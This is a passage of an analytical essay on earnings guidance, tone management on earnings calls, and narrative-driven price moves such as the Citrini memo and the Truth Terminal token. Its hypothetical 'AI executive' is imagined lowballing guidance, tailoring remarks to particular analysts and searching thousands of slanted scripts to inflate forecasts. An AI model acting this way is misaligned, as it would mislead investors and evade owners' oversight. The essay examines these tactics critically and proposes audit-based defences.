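Analysts have sometimes failed to adjust for the bias even when it is steady and the adjustment looks easy. Bartov and colleagues ended their paper by wondering how analysts could have underestimated Microsoft's quarterly earnings 47 times in a row. The analysts may not have been trying to correct their forecasts, because a client who owns the shares has little reason to complain when earnings beat the forecast.

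### Choosing who asks the questions

A company can also influence forecasts by choosing which analysts ask questions on its earnings call. A sceptic's question about unsold stock, for example, may force an answer that makes all the analysts revise their forecasts. In *Playing Favorites* (2013), Cohen, Lou and Malloy studied companies that "cast" their calls by taking questions disproportionately from the analysts who rated their shares most highly. These companies had higher returns in the short term and lower returns later, when bad news came out.

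*Casting conference calls*, a later version of the paper, reports that companies that cast their calls went on to have more negative surprises and to correct their past accounts more often. A trading strategy based on the difference between companies that did and didn't cast earned abnormal returns of up to 1.49% a month. The paper reports similar evidence from the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Japan. Casting was more common at companies that had high discretionary accruals, barely met forecasts, or were about to issue shares.

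Companies might call on friendly analysts out of habit, but habit would not easily explain why bad news follows. An AI executive could predict each analyst's question from old transcripts and choose questioners more precisely than a human could. This is an inference from what language models do well, and Cohen and colleagues did not test it. The company would also struggle to justify leaving out sceptics with the usual excuse that the call lasts only an hour, because a system that can answer eight questions can answer eighty and publish every answer.

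### What an AI executive could add to Alder's guidance

Guiding low benefits Alder mainly by protecting it against a miss. Suppose its own forecast of 55 cents is right on average, with a standard deviation of three cents, so the result is within three cents of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. Suppose also that EPS is reported in whole cents and that results in different quarters are independent.

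| Consensus forecast | Chance of missing next quarter | Chance of eight quarters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 55 cents | 43% | 1% |
| 51 cents | 7% | 58% |

With accurate guidance, Alder would meet or beat the forecast in about 57% of quarters. With low guidance it would do so in 93%, often enough to count as a habitual beater. If meeting the forecast adds 1.6% to the price, the extra 37 percentage points are worth about 24 cents a share on average, or $24 million across Alder's 100 million shares. This estimate uses the most favorable evidence, from 1983 to 1997, without adjustment. Based on Downing and Sharpe's evidence, the gain would be zero or less.

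Analysts could spot this cushion within two years, because Alder would beat the consensus by an average of four cents and chance alone would rarely move an eight-quarter average by more than two. They might then start adding four cents to Alder's guidance. If Alder later gave honest guidance of 55 cents, analysts would forecast 59 and the company would miss. Managers in Stein's model face the same trap, because one who stops borrowing from future profit looks worse than one who continues.

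The studies above all concern human managers, so any claim about what an AI executive would change is an inference. One change would come from better forecasting. If the AI cut the standard deviation of Alder's own forecast from three cents to one, a consensus of 54 cents would give the same 7% chance of a miss as 51 did before. Alder's guidance would be more accurate, and it would beat the consensus by only one cent on average, which would attract less attention. The AI could also guide accurately in quarters when a miss would do little harm and guide low in the quarter before a share issue. An average over eight quarters might not reveal that pattern.

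The AI could also build a model of each analyst. Suppose three analysts forecast 54, 56 and 58 cents before Alder gives its guidance, which has a midpoint of 51. From their past revisions, the AI estimates that they will move 90%, 80% and 50% of the way toward that midpoint:

- The first drops from 54 to 51.3.
- The second drops from 56 to 52.
- The third drops from 58 to 54.5.

The third analyst's forecast pulls the average up to 52.6. United States rules bar the company from privately giving that analyst important news, but the company can aim a public remark at one person. If the third analyst's forecasts have always reacted strongly to steel prices, a truthful paragraph on steel costs could lower that forecast while barely changing the other two. The AI could also publish early enough for slow analysts to revise before results day, since an old forecast left in the average makes the target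 harder to beat. A good investor relations team already knows some of these habits among the analysts who cover its company. An AI could learn the habits of every analyst and test thousands of combinations of range, date and wording.

As a fairly simple defence, owners can require the AI executive to record its own forecast before it drafts any guidance, and have an auditor compare the two each quarter. If the AI recorded a forecast of 55 cents but published a range of 50 to 52, the gap would be hard to justify, even though United States law protects many company forecasts from investors' lawsuits. The owners could also score the AI on how close its guidance comes to the result, penalising a beat of four cents as much as a miss of four.

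### If companies report twice a year

The SEC's proposal to make quarterly reports optional would change how often investors can check guidance against filed accounts. The SEC had not adopted it as a final rule by early December 2026. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, presented it as part of an effort to persuade companies to go and stay public. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, counted more than 170,000 original comment letters by August 8 and found that 99.5% opposed the proposal, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. A campaign called Keep It Quarterly encouraged people to write, so the count is better evidence of how strongly they felt than of whether the proposal is a good idea. According to the campaign's page, *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls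 It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), the chairman said that the letters reflected a misunderstanding and that the SEC was going ahead.

Companies and their lawyers mostly supported the SEC's proposal for optional half-yearly reporting, but *Commenting on the Comment Letters* (2026) names Eli Lilly as the only company its writer had seen announce a plan to switch. In May, the law firm Sidley thought a final rule could take effect in time for the annual reports that most companies file in early 2027 (*Public Company Advisory Update*, 2026). A company that chose half-yearly reporting in March 2027 would file its first half-year report that August, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*.

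If Alder switched but kept its quarterly earnings releases and guidance, investors would still get a number to compare with the forecast. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation points out in its comment letter that those releases are already voluntary (CCMR, 2026). According to Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News. So Why Keep It?*, the quarterly report rarely breaks earnings news but gives investors a standard, reviewed record. To test whether investors discounted managed earnings, Bartov and colleagues waited until companies had filed their quarterly reports, because only then could investors examine the accruals. Without a first-quarter filing, a beat that Alder achieved by cutting its warranty reserve could go unexamined until August.

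*Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) cites a 2011 study of annual results, which found that many companies published their earnings on the usual date even when their audits ran late. Those companies were more likely to revise the figures later.

Guidance would matter even more if Alder also stopped its quarterly releases. It would have fewer forecasts to beat, but each one could stand for months before investors saw results to compare it with. Shadow SEC (2026), a group of law professors who oppose the change, points out that the United States has no general rule requiring companies to announce important news promptly between reports. Alder's AI executive would therefore have more freedom to choose when investors heard from the company. Companies could also change their choice every year under the proposal, but one that returned to quarterly reporting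 would have to prepare the previous year's missing quarterly figures and have an auditor review them.

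## Stories that moved prices: a fictional AI scenario and a token promoted by a chatbot

Investors can check a company's numerical guidance against its next results, but a story about an industry's distant future can go untested for years. Under the valuation formula, a share price is still very sensitive to such a story. Two recent episodes show how far these stories may move prices. In one, a small research firm published an imagined history of the future, and in the other, an AI account on social media promoted a crypto token.

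### How a story spreads

Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, argued that popular stories help cause booms and recessions, and that they spread much as diseases do. By a narrative he meant a simple story that people want to repeat because it stirs others or serves their own interests. He borrowed a model of epidemics from 1927, which divides a population of N people into three groups. S is the number who have not yet taken up the story, I the number who are spreading it, and R the number who have lost interest. Three equations describe how the groups change over time:

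- dS/dt = −cSI. People take up the story by meeting those who spread it.
- dI/dt = cSI − rI. The number of spreaders grows with each convert and shrinks as people lose interest.
- dR/dt = rI. Those who lose interest stop spreading the story and do not take it up again.

The infection rate c measures how readily a newcomer becomes a spreader after meeting one. The recovery rate r is the share of spreaders who lose interest in each period, because they forget the story or because nothing reminds them of it any more.

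Shiller's example has 100 people, one initial spreader, a contagion rate (c) of 0.005 and a recovery rate (r) of 0.05. At first the spreader convinces an average of about half a person per period (0.005 × 99) and has only a 5% chance of losing interest, so the story spreads. The number of spreaders peaks at about 67, when ten people have yet to pick up the story. It then falls, although neither rate has changed, because spreaders rarely meet anyone who hasn't already heard it.

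How many people the story ever reaches depends on the ratio of the two rates. For the same 100 people, the equations give:

| c ÷ r | People the story eventually reaches |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | 14 |
| 0.012 | 35 |
| 0.014 | 53 |
| 0.020 | 80 |
| 0.100 (Shiller's example) | almost all |

Raising the ratio by a fifth, from 0.010 to 0.012, more than doubles the reach. Slightly better wording could therefore greatly increase the reach of a story near the threshold, but have little effect on one that would reach everybody anyway.

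One of Shiller's examples is the Laffer Curve, the idea that cutting very high tax rates can raise revenue. The economist Arthur Laffer reputedly drew it for White House officials in 1974, but it became famous only after 1978, when the journalist Jude Wanniski described him sketching it on a restaurant napkin. Newspaper mentions peaked in 1981, then declined for years. Shiller also cites work showing that a variant of the model fits the rise and fall of internet jokes reasonably well.

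But a hump-shaped curve is weak evidence of contagion, because mentions would also rise and fall if the press told everyone about an idea and readers then got bored. Shiller acknowledged that he knew of no controlled experiment showing that narratives cause economic fluctuations, and that the economy may influence the stories instead. The basic model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and it leaves out rival stories and evidence that a story is wrong.

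The equations also contain no price. *Thought Viruses and Asset Prices* (2018) adds one by letting an investment idea spread among investors. The share price goes through a boom and a bust as the number of people who hold the idea rises and falls. The same equations can also describe sound information gradually reaching more investors. *Epidemiological Expectations* (Carroll and Wang, 2022) surveys other economic research that uses such models.

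### A memo from 2028

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which it wrote with Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic collapse. In the introduction, Citrini and Shah call it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the scenario, AI works as well as its supporters hope. Companies replace office workers with it, the workers spend less, and companies that sell to them protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more jobs. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The memo tells part of this history through invented news headlines credited to Bloomberg and the Financial Times. In one, the software company ServiceNow reports that growth in new contracts has slowed from 23% to 14%.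 The headlines carried future dates, so readers in February could tell that the results weren't real.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, and several companies in the scenario fell much further. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) gives the falls for American Express, Capital One and KKR, and Nazareth, in *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles*, gives the one for DoorDash:

| | Fall on February 23 | What happens to it in the scenario |
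|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | over 6.5% | AI agents compare dozens of cheap rival delivery apps |
| American Express | 7.2% | Its customers lose their jobs and AI agents avoid card fees |
| Capital One | 8.8% | AI agents avoid card fees |
| KKR | 8.9% | Loans to software companies default |

Uber and Mastercard, which the memo also mentions, fell by at least 4%, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk*. Shares can fall this much even if investors don't believe in a collapse. In the valuation formula, a share that investors price for 3% growth loses 7.2% of its value if they come to expect about 2.6%.

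According to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, about 16 million people read the memo on the social network X, and Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the housing market before 2008, shared it. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

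The memo was only part of the explanation, because investors had plenty of other news that day. The Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on Friday, and he had responded with a new global tariff, which he then raised from 10% to 15%. Anthropic said that its Claude Code tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers, and IBM fell 13%. Investors in private credit were already nervous because one lender, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals, which could have pushed KKR down even without the memo. MGM Resorts fell 6.9%, nearly as much as American Express, although AI agents pose no obvious threat to casinos.

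Linas's newsletter attributes the whole 821-point fall in the Dow Jones index to the memo and lists IBM among the companies hurt by it. But the Dow is the sum of its companies' share prices divided by about 0.16, so IBM's fall of $33.78 a share alone took roughly 200 points off the index.

The sell-off had also begun before the memo existed. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on February 12 as investors punished companies that AI might hurt. A day earlier, Citrini (2026) had described a slump in software shares already under way and wrote that "the threat of a threat was enough to reprice them". Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted with surprise that the S&P 500 was roughly flat and briefly rose when the market opened on Monday, the day after the memo came out. The memo could have taken a few hours to move prices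 as it spread from person to person, but so could the tariff news.

Every industry that the memo singled out as highly exposed fell that day, according to Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026). This is weak evidence that the memo caused the falls, because Citrini chose companies that already seemed vulnerable to AI, and those would probably have fallen most in any AI scare. A fairer test would compare the companies it named with equally vulnerable ones it left out.

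The reasons people gave for the falls are better evidence. Briefing.com's report doesn't mention Citrini, but it attributes the fall in payment shares to fears that AI could slow spending by people with high incomes, which is the memo's argument and an unusual reason to sell American Express. The memo probably contributed to the falls in payment and delivery shares. Its effect on IBM was probably small, and its effect on the market as a whole is unknown.

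Even if the memo did lower share prices, that would not show that investors were fooled. The memo contained no new facts about DoorDash, but an argument that investors had not considered can be a good reason to change a valuation. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal arguing that the scenario ignored basic economics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Citrini does not seem to have written the memo to profit from falls in ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, three of the companies it named, since Oninvest reported that Citrini had made no bets against them.

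Journalists have continued to connect Citrini's writing with price moves. In November, MarketWatch's *Research firm declares 'end of the AI trade as we know it'* (2026) said moves in Asian shares reflected a new Citrini report. Reporters have to explain price moves the same day, and one striking essay is a more satisfying explanation than many smaller causes.

### Truth Terminal and its token

In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a digital artist and researcher in New Zealand, launched Truth Terminal, an AI account on X. Ayrey had earlier left two copies of Anthropic's Claude to talk to each other, and their conversations produced a joke religion based on "Goatse", a notorious obscene image from the early internet. He then trained a version of Meta's Llama model on related material. The account posted crude jokes, philosophical musings, prophecies about the religion and requests for money. In July 2024 the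 venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin.

On October 10, 2024, an anonymous person created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can make a crypto token in minutes. X users pointed it out to the chatbot Truth Terminal, which endorsed it and kept posting about it. Within about a week, the tokens had a combined market value of more than $300 million. It peaked at about $1.3 billion in mid-November and had fallen by more than 90% by the spring of 2025.

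GOAT pays its holders nothing, so the valuation formula gives it a value of zero. Its price depended entirely on what buyers thought later buyers would pay. The AI's influence is easier to see than Citrini's because GOAT had no earnings or products to explain its rise and would hardly have existed without the account's jokes. But crypto prices generally jumped after the United States election that November, so the posts do not account for the whole peak.

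Ayrey approved Truth Terminal's posts before they appeared and controlled the wallet to which supporters sent GOAT tokens, although press coverage often presented Truth Terminal as an AI that had made itself a millionaire. He said he held some of the tokens himself. The public did not see the posts he rejected, which resemble Alder's unused drafts. The episode is good evidence that text from an AI can start a craze, but it gives little reason to think that an AI can plan one.

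Both stories moved prices without a false financial statement. Citrini labelled its memo as a scenario, and Truth Terminal joked about a token that had no financial accounts. In both cases, other people mostly spread the story, and some of them had money at stake. Everyone who bought GOAT had a reason to recruit the next buyer, which means a higher contagion rate (c) in Shiller's model. Investors who had bet against software shares had a similar reason to spread the memo.

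Coordinated false stories about companies are a different problem, because somebody invents an event, such as a chief executive's arrest, and uses fake accounts to make the story look widely believed. Beall, Blask and Reynolds (2026), in *Narrative Integrity Risk*, argue that AI-enabled market manipulation of this kind is already well underway, but their examples don't establish it. They describe about 770 AI-generated advertisements with fabricated arrest photographs, which lured people into crypto scams and were not aimed at a share price. Their main market example is Silicon Valley Bank, which lost more than $42 billion in deposits in one day in 2023. Apparent depositors had posted about the bank's problems and their plans to withdraw, but those posts were not shown to be false or coordinated. A company can rebut an invented arrest by producing the executive, but a scenario about 2028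 is harder to rebut.

### When the company tells the story

*Narratives in economics* (2021) points out that the narratives Shiller describes form and spread from the bottom up. A listed company's story starts at the top, with an earnings call that reaches all its analysts at once, so it begins with many potential spreaders instead of one.

The company can also keep reminding investors of its story. *An Epidemiological Model of Stock Investors* uses survey data from 1989 to estimate that professional investors lose about half their interest in a fast-rising share within six months. At that rate, about 70% would remain after three months, when the next earnings call could revive it. In Shiller's terms, regular calls lower r, the rate at which people lose interest. Neither Citrini nor Truth Terminal could do this through scheduled calls.

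Private information makes a larger difference. Citrini could not see DoorDash's orders, so readers could judge its scenario only as an argument. If Alder's AI executive published a scenario in which demand for home repairs doubles by 2030, investors would reasonably wonder whether it had seen something in Alder's order book. Calling it a "scenario" would be a weaker warning, because the AI might know which parts were already coming true. If orders were falling, the scenario would mislead investors.

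An outsider can be more persuasive than a company when investors distrust the company's optimism about itself. A research firm that had not bet against DoorDash may be more believable about DoorDash's future than DoorDash is. A company also has duties that an anonymous token creator can ignore in practice. It must publish accounts, which will eventually contradict a story that was wrong, and investors can sue if it misled them.

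Companies now also have a defensive reason to tell such stories. Axios reports that communications specialists advise companies to explain how AI strengthens their business, and why AI cannot replace it, before a viral essay shapes how people see them. An AI executive could publish a reply within minutes of such an essay. A fast reply would help most while the essay was still spreading, but it would leave little time to check whether the reassurance was true.

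An AI executive could also search for stories that spread. According to Shiller, people who craft narratives work by trial and error, and a successful one may have only a few hits in a lifetime of failures. An AI executive could easily produce many stories, but choosing the one that will spread is harder. Shiller compares the problem to forecasting which films will succeed, which even experienced studios do badly. Alder's system would have to predict how analysts react, whether they repeat the story to clients, and whether those clients repeat it to others. It is much easier to predict how a known audience, such as the dozen analysts on an earnings call, will react to a short message.

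## Rewording an earnings call while the numbers stay the same

To choose among the 1,000 accurate call scripts in act (c), Alder's AI executive needs a way to predict how much each would raise analysts' forecasts. Accounting researchers have built measures it could use, though they built them to study whether human managers slant their wording and whether investors notice.

### Counting cheerful words

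The simplest way to measure tone, meaning how optimistic or pessimistic a text is apart from its numbers, is to count words from a list. General-purpose lists work badly on company reports. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) checked a widely used Harvard dictionary against annual reports from 1994 to 2008 and found that almost three-quarters of the words the dictionary marked as negative are not normally negative in finance. "Tax" and "liability", for example, appear in the reports of healthy companies. Loughran and McDonald compiled new lists for financial text.

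Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, applied those lists to 14,475 annual earnings releases from 1997 to 2007:

tone = (positive words − negative words) ÷ total words

Good results justify a positive tone, so the study used a regression to predict each release's tone from thirteen measures investors could already see, including profit, share returns, size, volatility and analysts' forecasts for the next year. The part of tone that the regression leaves unexplained is called "abnormal tone". Like discretionary accruals, it can have innocent causes, such as a manager's honest private knowledge, personal style or chance. The thirteen measures explained only 4.4% of the variation in tone, so nearly all of the variation counts as abnormal, and much of that is probably noise.

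Profits fell after releases with an abnormally positive tone. They should have risen if managers were using that tone to signal good prospects that the accounts could not yet show. A one-standard-deviation increase in abnormal tone, about seven extra positive words (net of negative ones) in a 1,000-word release, was associated with profits that were lower by 0.20% of assets a year later and by 0.41% three years later. The three-year figure equals about 11% of the median company's profit.

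Abnormal tone was also higher when managers had reason to want a high share price. Companies that sounded too cheerful were more likely to have just met the consensus forecast, and more likely to issue shares or make an acquisition in the following year. A one-standard-deviation increase in abnormal tone raised the odds of a later restatement for accounting irregularities by 11.3% over two years. The tone was gloomier than the figures justified around grants of stock options, when a chief executive gains from a low share price, which is a pattern that a naturally cheerful temperament would not produce.

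Investors at first responded to the extra optimism. Huang and colleagues found that it was associated with higher returns when the release came out and lower returns over the next one and two quarters. Other researchers had found that optimistic releases came before better profits, and Huang and colleagues agree that this holds for the part of the tone that a company's figures justify. They also found that companies with little room left to raise profit through accruals relied more on tone, which suggests that an AI executive that could do no more of act (a) might turn to act (c).

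### Making bad news hard to read

A company can also bury bad news in long sentences. In 2008 the accounting researcher Feng Li measured the readability of annual reports with the Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The result is roughly the years of schooling a reader needs. A report with 25-word sentences and 20% long words scores 18. Li found that companies with lower profits had less readable reports, and that among profitable companies, those with more readable reports had longer-lasting profits. According to Huang and colleagues, he concluded that managers write obscurely to hide weak results. But a bad year may simply take more explaining, since a factory closure and a lawsuit need more words than a 5% rise in sales.

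Obscurity matters to act (c) because it strengthens the effect of tone. Research described in IR Impact's *The negative side of positive language* (2014) suggests that investors respond mostly to substance rather than wording when a text is easy to read, but that tone has a marked effect when it is hard to read, especially on less sophisticated investors.

Companies seem to gain mostly time from evasive wording. An analysis of prepared remarks from more than 60,000 calls, reported in IR Impact's *IR papers* (2023), found that investors reacted more negatively when managers made heavy use of hypothetical statements about the future, but saw through the tactic only gradually. *Straight Talkers and Vague Talkers* (Dzieliński, Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that analysts and the stock market respond less, and more slowly, to managers who habitually say "probably" or "maybe". Euphemisms may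 work similarly. *Stiff Business Headwinds and Uncharted Economic Waters* (Suslava, 2021) argues that they soften bad news and delay the market's response to it.

### Matera's simulated calls

These studies compare different companies or different years. They cannot show what analysts would have done if the same company had described the same results in other words, because each call happens only once. Matera (2025), in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, used language models to simulate the reworded call.

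The study covers 35,203 annual earnings calls by 5,370 US companies and uses only the executives' prepared remarks, which average about 3,000 words. For each call, Matera took the median of the profit forecasts that analysts issued in the next 15 days for one, two and three years ahead. The experiment then had three steps.

1. Matera built a model to predict those forecasts. A program hid every figure and date in the transcript, and a small language model called FinBERT turned the remaining words into 768 numbers that represent their meaning. The predictor combined these with 446 financial measures, such as past profits and the latest earnings surprise. It learned from the earlier 70% of calls, and Matera tested it on the rest. A similar model learned to predict what the companies went on to earn.
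2. Meta's Llama 3 rewrote the remarks, paragraph by paragraph, in six ways. The rewrites gave stronger guidance, used more jargon, sounded more confident, dwelt on the world economy, sounded more optimistic, or stressed risk and uncertainty. A second copy of Llama compared each rewrite with the original. Matera discarded any that failed to keep the figures and structure or did not clearly change the tone.
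3. Matera put the rewritten calls through both predictors, leaving the financial measures as they were:

predicted effect = prediction for the rewritten call − prediction for the original call

The results are estimates of how analysts would have responded to the rewritten calls, which no analyst read. A model produced the estimates based on how analysts responded to real calls.

Matera measures profits as a percentage of the share price and reports the effects in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At a share price of $40, one basis point equals 0.4 cents of annual earnings per share.

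| What the rewrite stressed | Predicted change in analysts' forecasts | Predicted change in later profits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | +34.88 | +25.76 |
| Guidance | +10.84 | +19.43 |
| World economy | +10.84 | −19.43 |
| Confidence | +6.09 | +25.76 |
| Uncertainty | −9.22 | −41.09 |

Matera concludes that analysts overreact to optimism and to talk about the world economy, underreact to uncertainty, confidence and guidance, and give jargon about the right weight. For Alder, which earns about $2 a share a year, the optimistic rewrite would raise forecasts by about 14 cents, or 7%. The rewrite that stressed risk would lower them by less than 4 cents, even though later profits would be about 16 cents lower.

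Some of these figures look doubtful. Three of them appear twice, and 19.43 appears once with each sign. The figures come from the paper's introduction, and none of its tables lists the effects. The paper's later discussion differs from the introduction in describing the effect of stressing the world economy as positive and the effects of confidence on forecasts and later profits as similar in size. The uncertainty figures do not repeat, and the paper's conclusion supports the direction of the results for optimism and uncertainty. Those directions are safer to rely on than the exact size of any effect.

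### Where the rewrites change more than the wording

Several of the example rewrites in Matera's paper change what the company claims. In one, a quarter that was in line with expectations surpasses them in the optimistic version. In another, executives think a new product will do well although its launch is at an early stage, and in the confident version the product is "already exceeding expectations". A check on the figures would find nothing wrong, because none have changed, but a real company that reworded its claims this way might be lying. Analysts should raise their forecasts when a company says it has beaten its own expectations. So part of the 35 basis points is probably a reasonable response to a new claim, and accurate rewording alone would probably have a smaller effect.

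The jargon example is a cleaner test because the new wording is longer but adds no information. A company that "streamlined operations" is now described as having an "optimized" operational footprint and "agile capacity realignment".

The column for later profits can also mislead. Rewriting an old script cannot change what the company earned, so the column shows what companies tended to earn when their calls sounded similar to the rewritten script. Optimistic executives often have good reasons, such as a full order book. If an AI executive adds the optimism, the company has no more orders than before. The gap between the two columns for optimism is only about 9 basis points, but for a company that merely rewords its script, the whole rise of 35 basis points would be unjustified.

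Huang and colleagues found that a more positive tone than the figures justified came before lower profits, while Matera's model predicts higher profits, even with the financial measures held fixed. The difference could come from the rewritten claims, the later period, or the use of calls rather than press releases. Huang and colleagues' result is the more relevant warning for act (c), because the unjustified tone was strongest where managers had a motive to choose it for effect.

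### Real analysts and investors

Evidence from real forecasts supports part of Matera's result. *Narrative Forecasts* (Chen, Montone and colleagues, 2026) found that managers' sentiment on earnings calls predicts how analysts revise their forecasts, and that these revisions lead to systematic errors. The link was stronger for the prepared remarks, the part of the call that an AI executive could most easily optimise, than for the question session.

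Large investors may be harder to influence with a script. *Who Listens to Corporate Conference Calls?* found that institutions traded on the tone of calls from 2006 to 2018, both immediately and for up to four weeks, but responded more strongly to the question session. In *Why Don't Analysts Always Value Earnings Conference Calls?*, Basu and Xiang (2020) found that analysts' forecasts became no more accurate around calls, and no closer to one another. They suggest that analysts who already have private information ignore the information in the call.

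Experiments give better evidence about cause, because the researcher decides who reads which wording. UNSW BusinessThink's *How a CEO's words move markets* describes two randomised experiments with more than 800 participants. Language about pursuing gains did not make people more favorable to a company overall, but it increased the reward for beating expectations. *How CEO Language Can Amplify or Cushion Earnings Surprises* (Andrus, 2026) reports that the same project also examined market reactions for large listed companies. In a seminar abstract for *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Matera (2026) reports a similar result from the simulated calls, in which optimistic language gives the latest earnings surprise more weight in the predicted forecasts and language about risk gives it less. Acts (a) and (c) may therefore have a larger effect together than separately, since a cheerful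 script would increase the reward for a one-cent beat.

### Act (c) as a search

Matera's paper presents its method as a practical tool that managers could use to try out different framings before a call. With a loop around it, the tool becomes act (c):

1. Alder's AI executive gives a language model the quarter's facts and asks for 1,000 scripts.
2. It discards every script that contains a statement the company's records don't support.
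3. It predicts the consensus forecast that would follow each remaining script.
4. It keeps the best ten, asks for 100 variations of each, and scores again.

The loop stops when the scores stop rising. If scripts that mention falling orders late score higher, more of them survive each round.

Accurate scripts can still differ a good deal. Suppose orders for Alder's drills rose 6% and orders for its saws fell 4%. A script can open with either, give the drills three paragraphs and the saws one sentence, or compare drill orders with last year's and saw orders with those of an earlier, worse year. Choices like these affect prices. The American Accounting Association describes research by Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh which found that investors over-react when a company puts a figure in the headline of its earnings release, and that they don't fully allow for managers' habit of picking temporary good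 news. Bochkay, Hales and Chava (2020) found in *Hyperbole or Reality?* that trading is heavier around calls with more extreme language, even after allowing for whether the words are positive or negative.

The scoring step has become more realistic as language models have improved. *The News in Earnings Announcement Disclosures* (Siano, 2025) found that a language model's reading of earnings releases explains three times as much of the immediate price movement as word lists and older machine-learning measures do. Most of the news came from text that describes numbers, which Alder cannot change. But much of it also came at the beginning of a release, and Alder can choose what to put there.

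### Why the gain may shrink

A scoring model makes errors, and a search for the highest score also finds drafts that the model overrates. Suppose the drafts' real effects on the annual forecast have a standard deviation of one cent, and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of two cents. If both follow a bell curve and are independent, then:

real gain = predicted gain × 1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = one-fifth of the predicted gain

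| Drafts | Predicted gain from the best draft | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 cents | 0.7 cents |
| 100 | 5.6 cents | 1.1 cents |
| 1,000 | 7.2 cents | 1.4 cents |
| 10,000 | 8.6 cents | 1.7 cents |

Going from 1,000 drafts to 10,000 adds only about a third of a cent. Repeating the loop could do worse than that, because each round makes the script less like the human calls the model was trained on, and the model's errors may be larger on such scripts.

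Matera's results suggest that the errors would be large. The predictor explains 69.4% of the variation in one-year forecasts, but it explains 68.5% from the financial measures alone, and those are identical for all 1,000 of Alder's drafts. The text alone can explain at least a quarter of the variation, but the financial measures also explain most of that. It is unknown whether the predictor can rank two versions of one call, since analysts only ever heard one of them.

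Alder would also learn slowly from its mistakes. A company that tests customer emails can send thousands and count the replies. Alder holds four calls a year and delivers one script at each, so it would take years to find out whether its scores meant anything. A supplier that wrote scripts for hundreds of companies could learn much faster.

Analysts would also adapt. The predictor is based on how they responded to scripts that people wrote. If they came to expect that Alder had picked its script from 1,000 versions, they could discount its cheerful tone. Some could use a language model to remove the adjectives and list what had changed since the last call, and companies might then start writing for that software. As in Stein's model, a company that went back to a plain script would sound as if something had gone wrong.

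Even if the search works, Alder still has to report its results. Suppose the chosen script raises forecasts by 14 cents for the year, or 3.5 cents a quarter, and Alder earns what it would have earned anyway. The estimates by Bartov and colleagues, which made low guidance look profitable, imply that the higher forecast adds about 2.6 cents to the share price and the miss takes away about 5.4, so shareholders lose almost 3 cents a share over the quarter. Someone who sells between the call and the results keeps the gain, which fits the finding that abnormal tone is higher before companies issue shares.

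Whether or not a true but slanted script is legal, Alder's owners could remove the slant by changing what the search rewards. If Alder's own forecast for the year is $2.05, the system could keep the draft that it predicts will bring analysts' forecasts closest to $2.05, rather than one that takes them to $2.15. The scores would be just as unreliable, but the search would no longer favor errors in one direction. In a risky year it might well choose a gloomier script than a human chief executive would write, because in Matera's predictions analysts lower their forecasts after a warning by less than a quarter of what later profits would justify.

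## Companies that already use AI to write and voice their disclosures

Alder's AI executive writes call scripts, ranks them and chooses one. Real companies mostly use language models for less, such as writing a first draft that a person then rewrites. Enough companies now do this for researchers to compare AI-written disclosures with human ones. In April 2026, one bank went further and opened an earnings call with an AI copy of its chief executive's voice.

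### How common it is

The most recent figures come from a UK survey that ran from February to April 2026. In it, 39% of organisations said they used generative AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, in their corporate reporting. Another 31% were piloting them and 18% were considering them within a year, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting*. The council, which regulates company reporting and auditing in the UK, commissioned Lancaster University to run the survey and to interview 39 people who prepare, audit or advise on company reports.

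Only 103 people answered the survey, and 44 of them worked at financial companies, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *AI in corporate reporting* (2026). Financial companies are further ahead with AI than others, so the share among all UK companies is probably lower than 39%.

Among the 70 organisations that used or piloted generative AI, 61% said it drafted narrative sections and 57% said it copyedited them. The interviewees described a more modest role, in which AI updated last year's text or described a chart, while people wrote the opinions and forecasts. Reporting teams feared errors and wanted investors to hear an authentic management voice. The Financial Reporting Council's *Corporate reporting remains human-led amid growing adoption of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that use in the financial statements themselves remained limited. Of Alder's four acts, (c) is therefore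 much closer to current practice than (a).

Of those organisations, 36% already used AI to check the tone of their text, and 43% planned to do so within a year. Investor relations teams also used it to analyse earnings calls, investors' questions and competitors' announcements. A team that can score the tone of a draft and predict what analysts will ask has most of the tools it needs for act (c). The survey does not show that any company has combined these tools, and a tone check can be used to remove optimism as well as add it.

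Senior staff reported AI drafting significantly less often than junior staff, perhaps because they rarely see a first draft. A chief executive could therefore approve wording without knowing that a model wrote it. Fewer than half of the organisations had made human review of AI output mandatory. Only 17% gave auditors access to the AI tools, logs or outputs. An auditor would need that access to find Alder's 999 rejected scripts.

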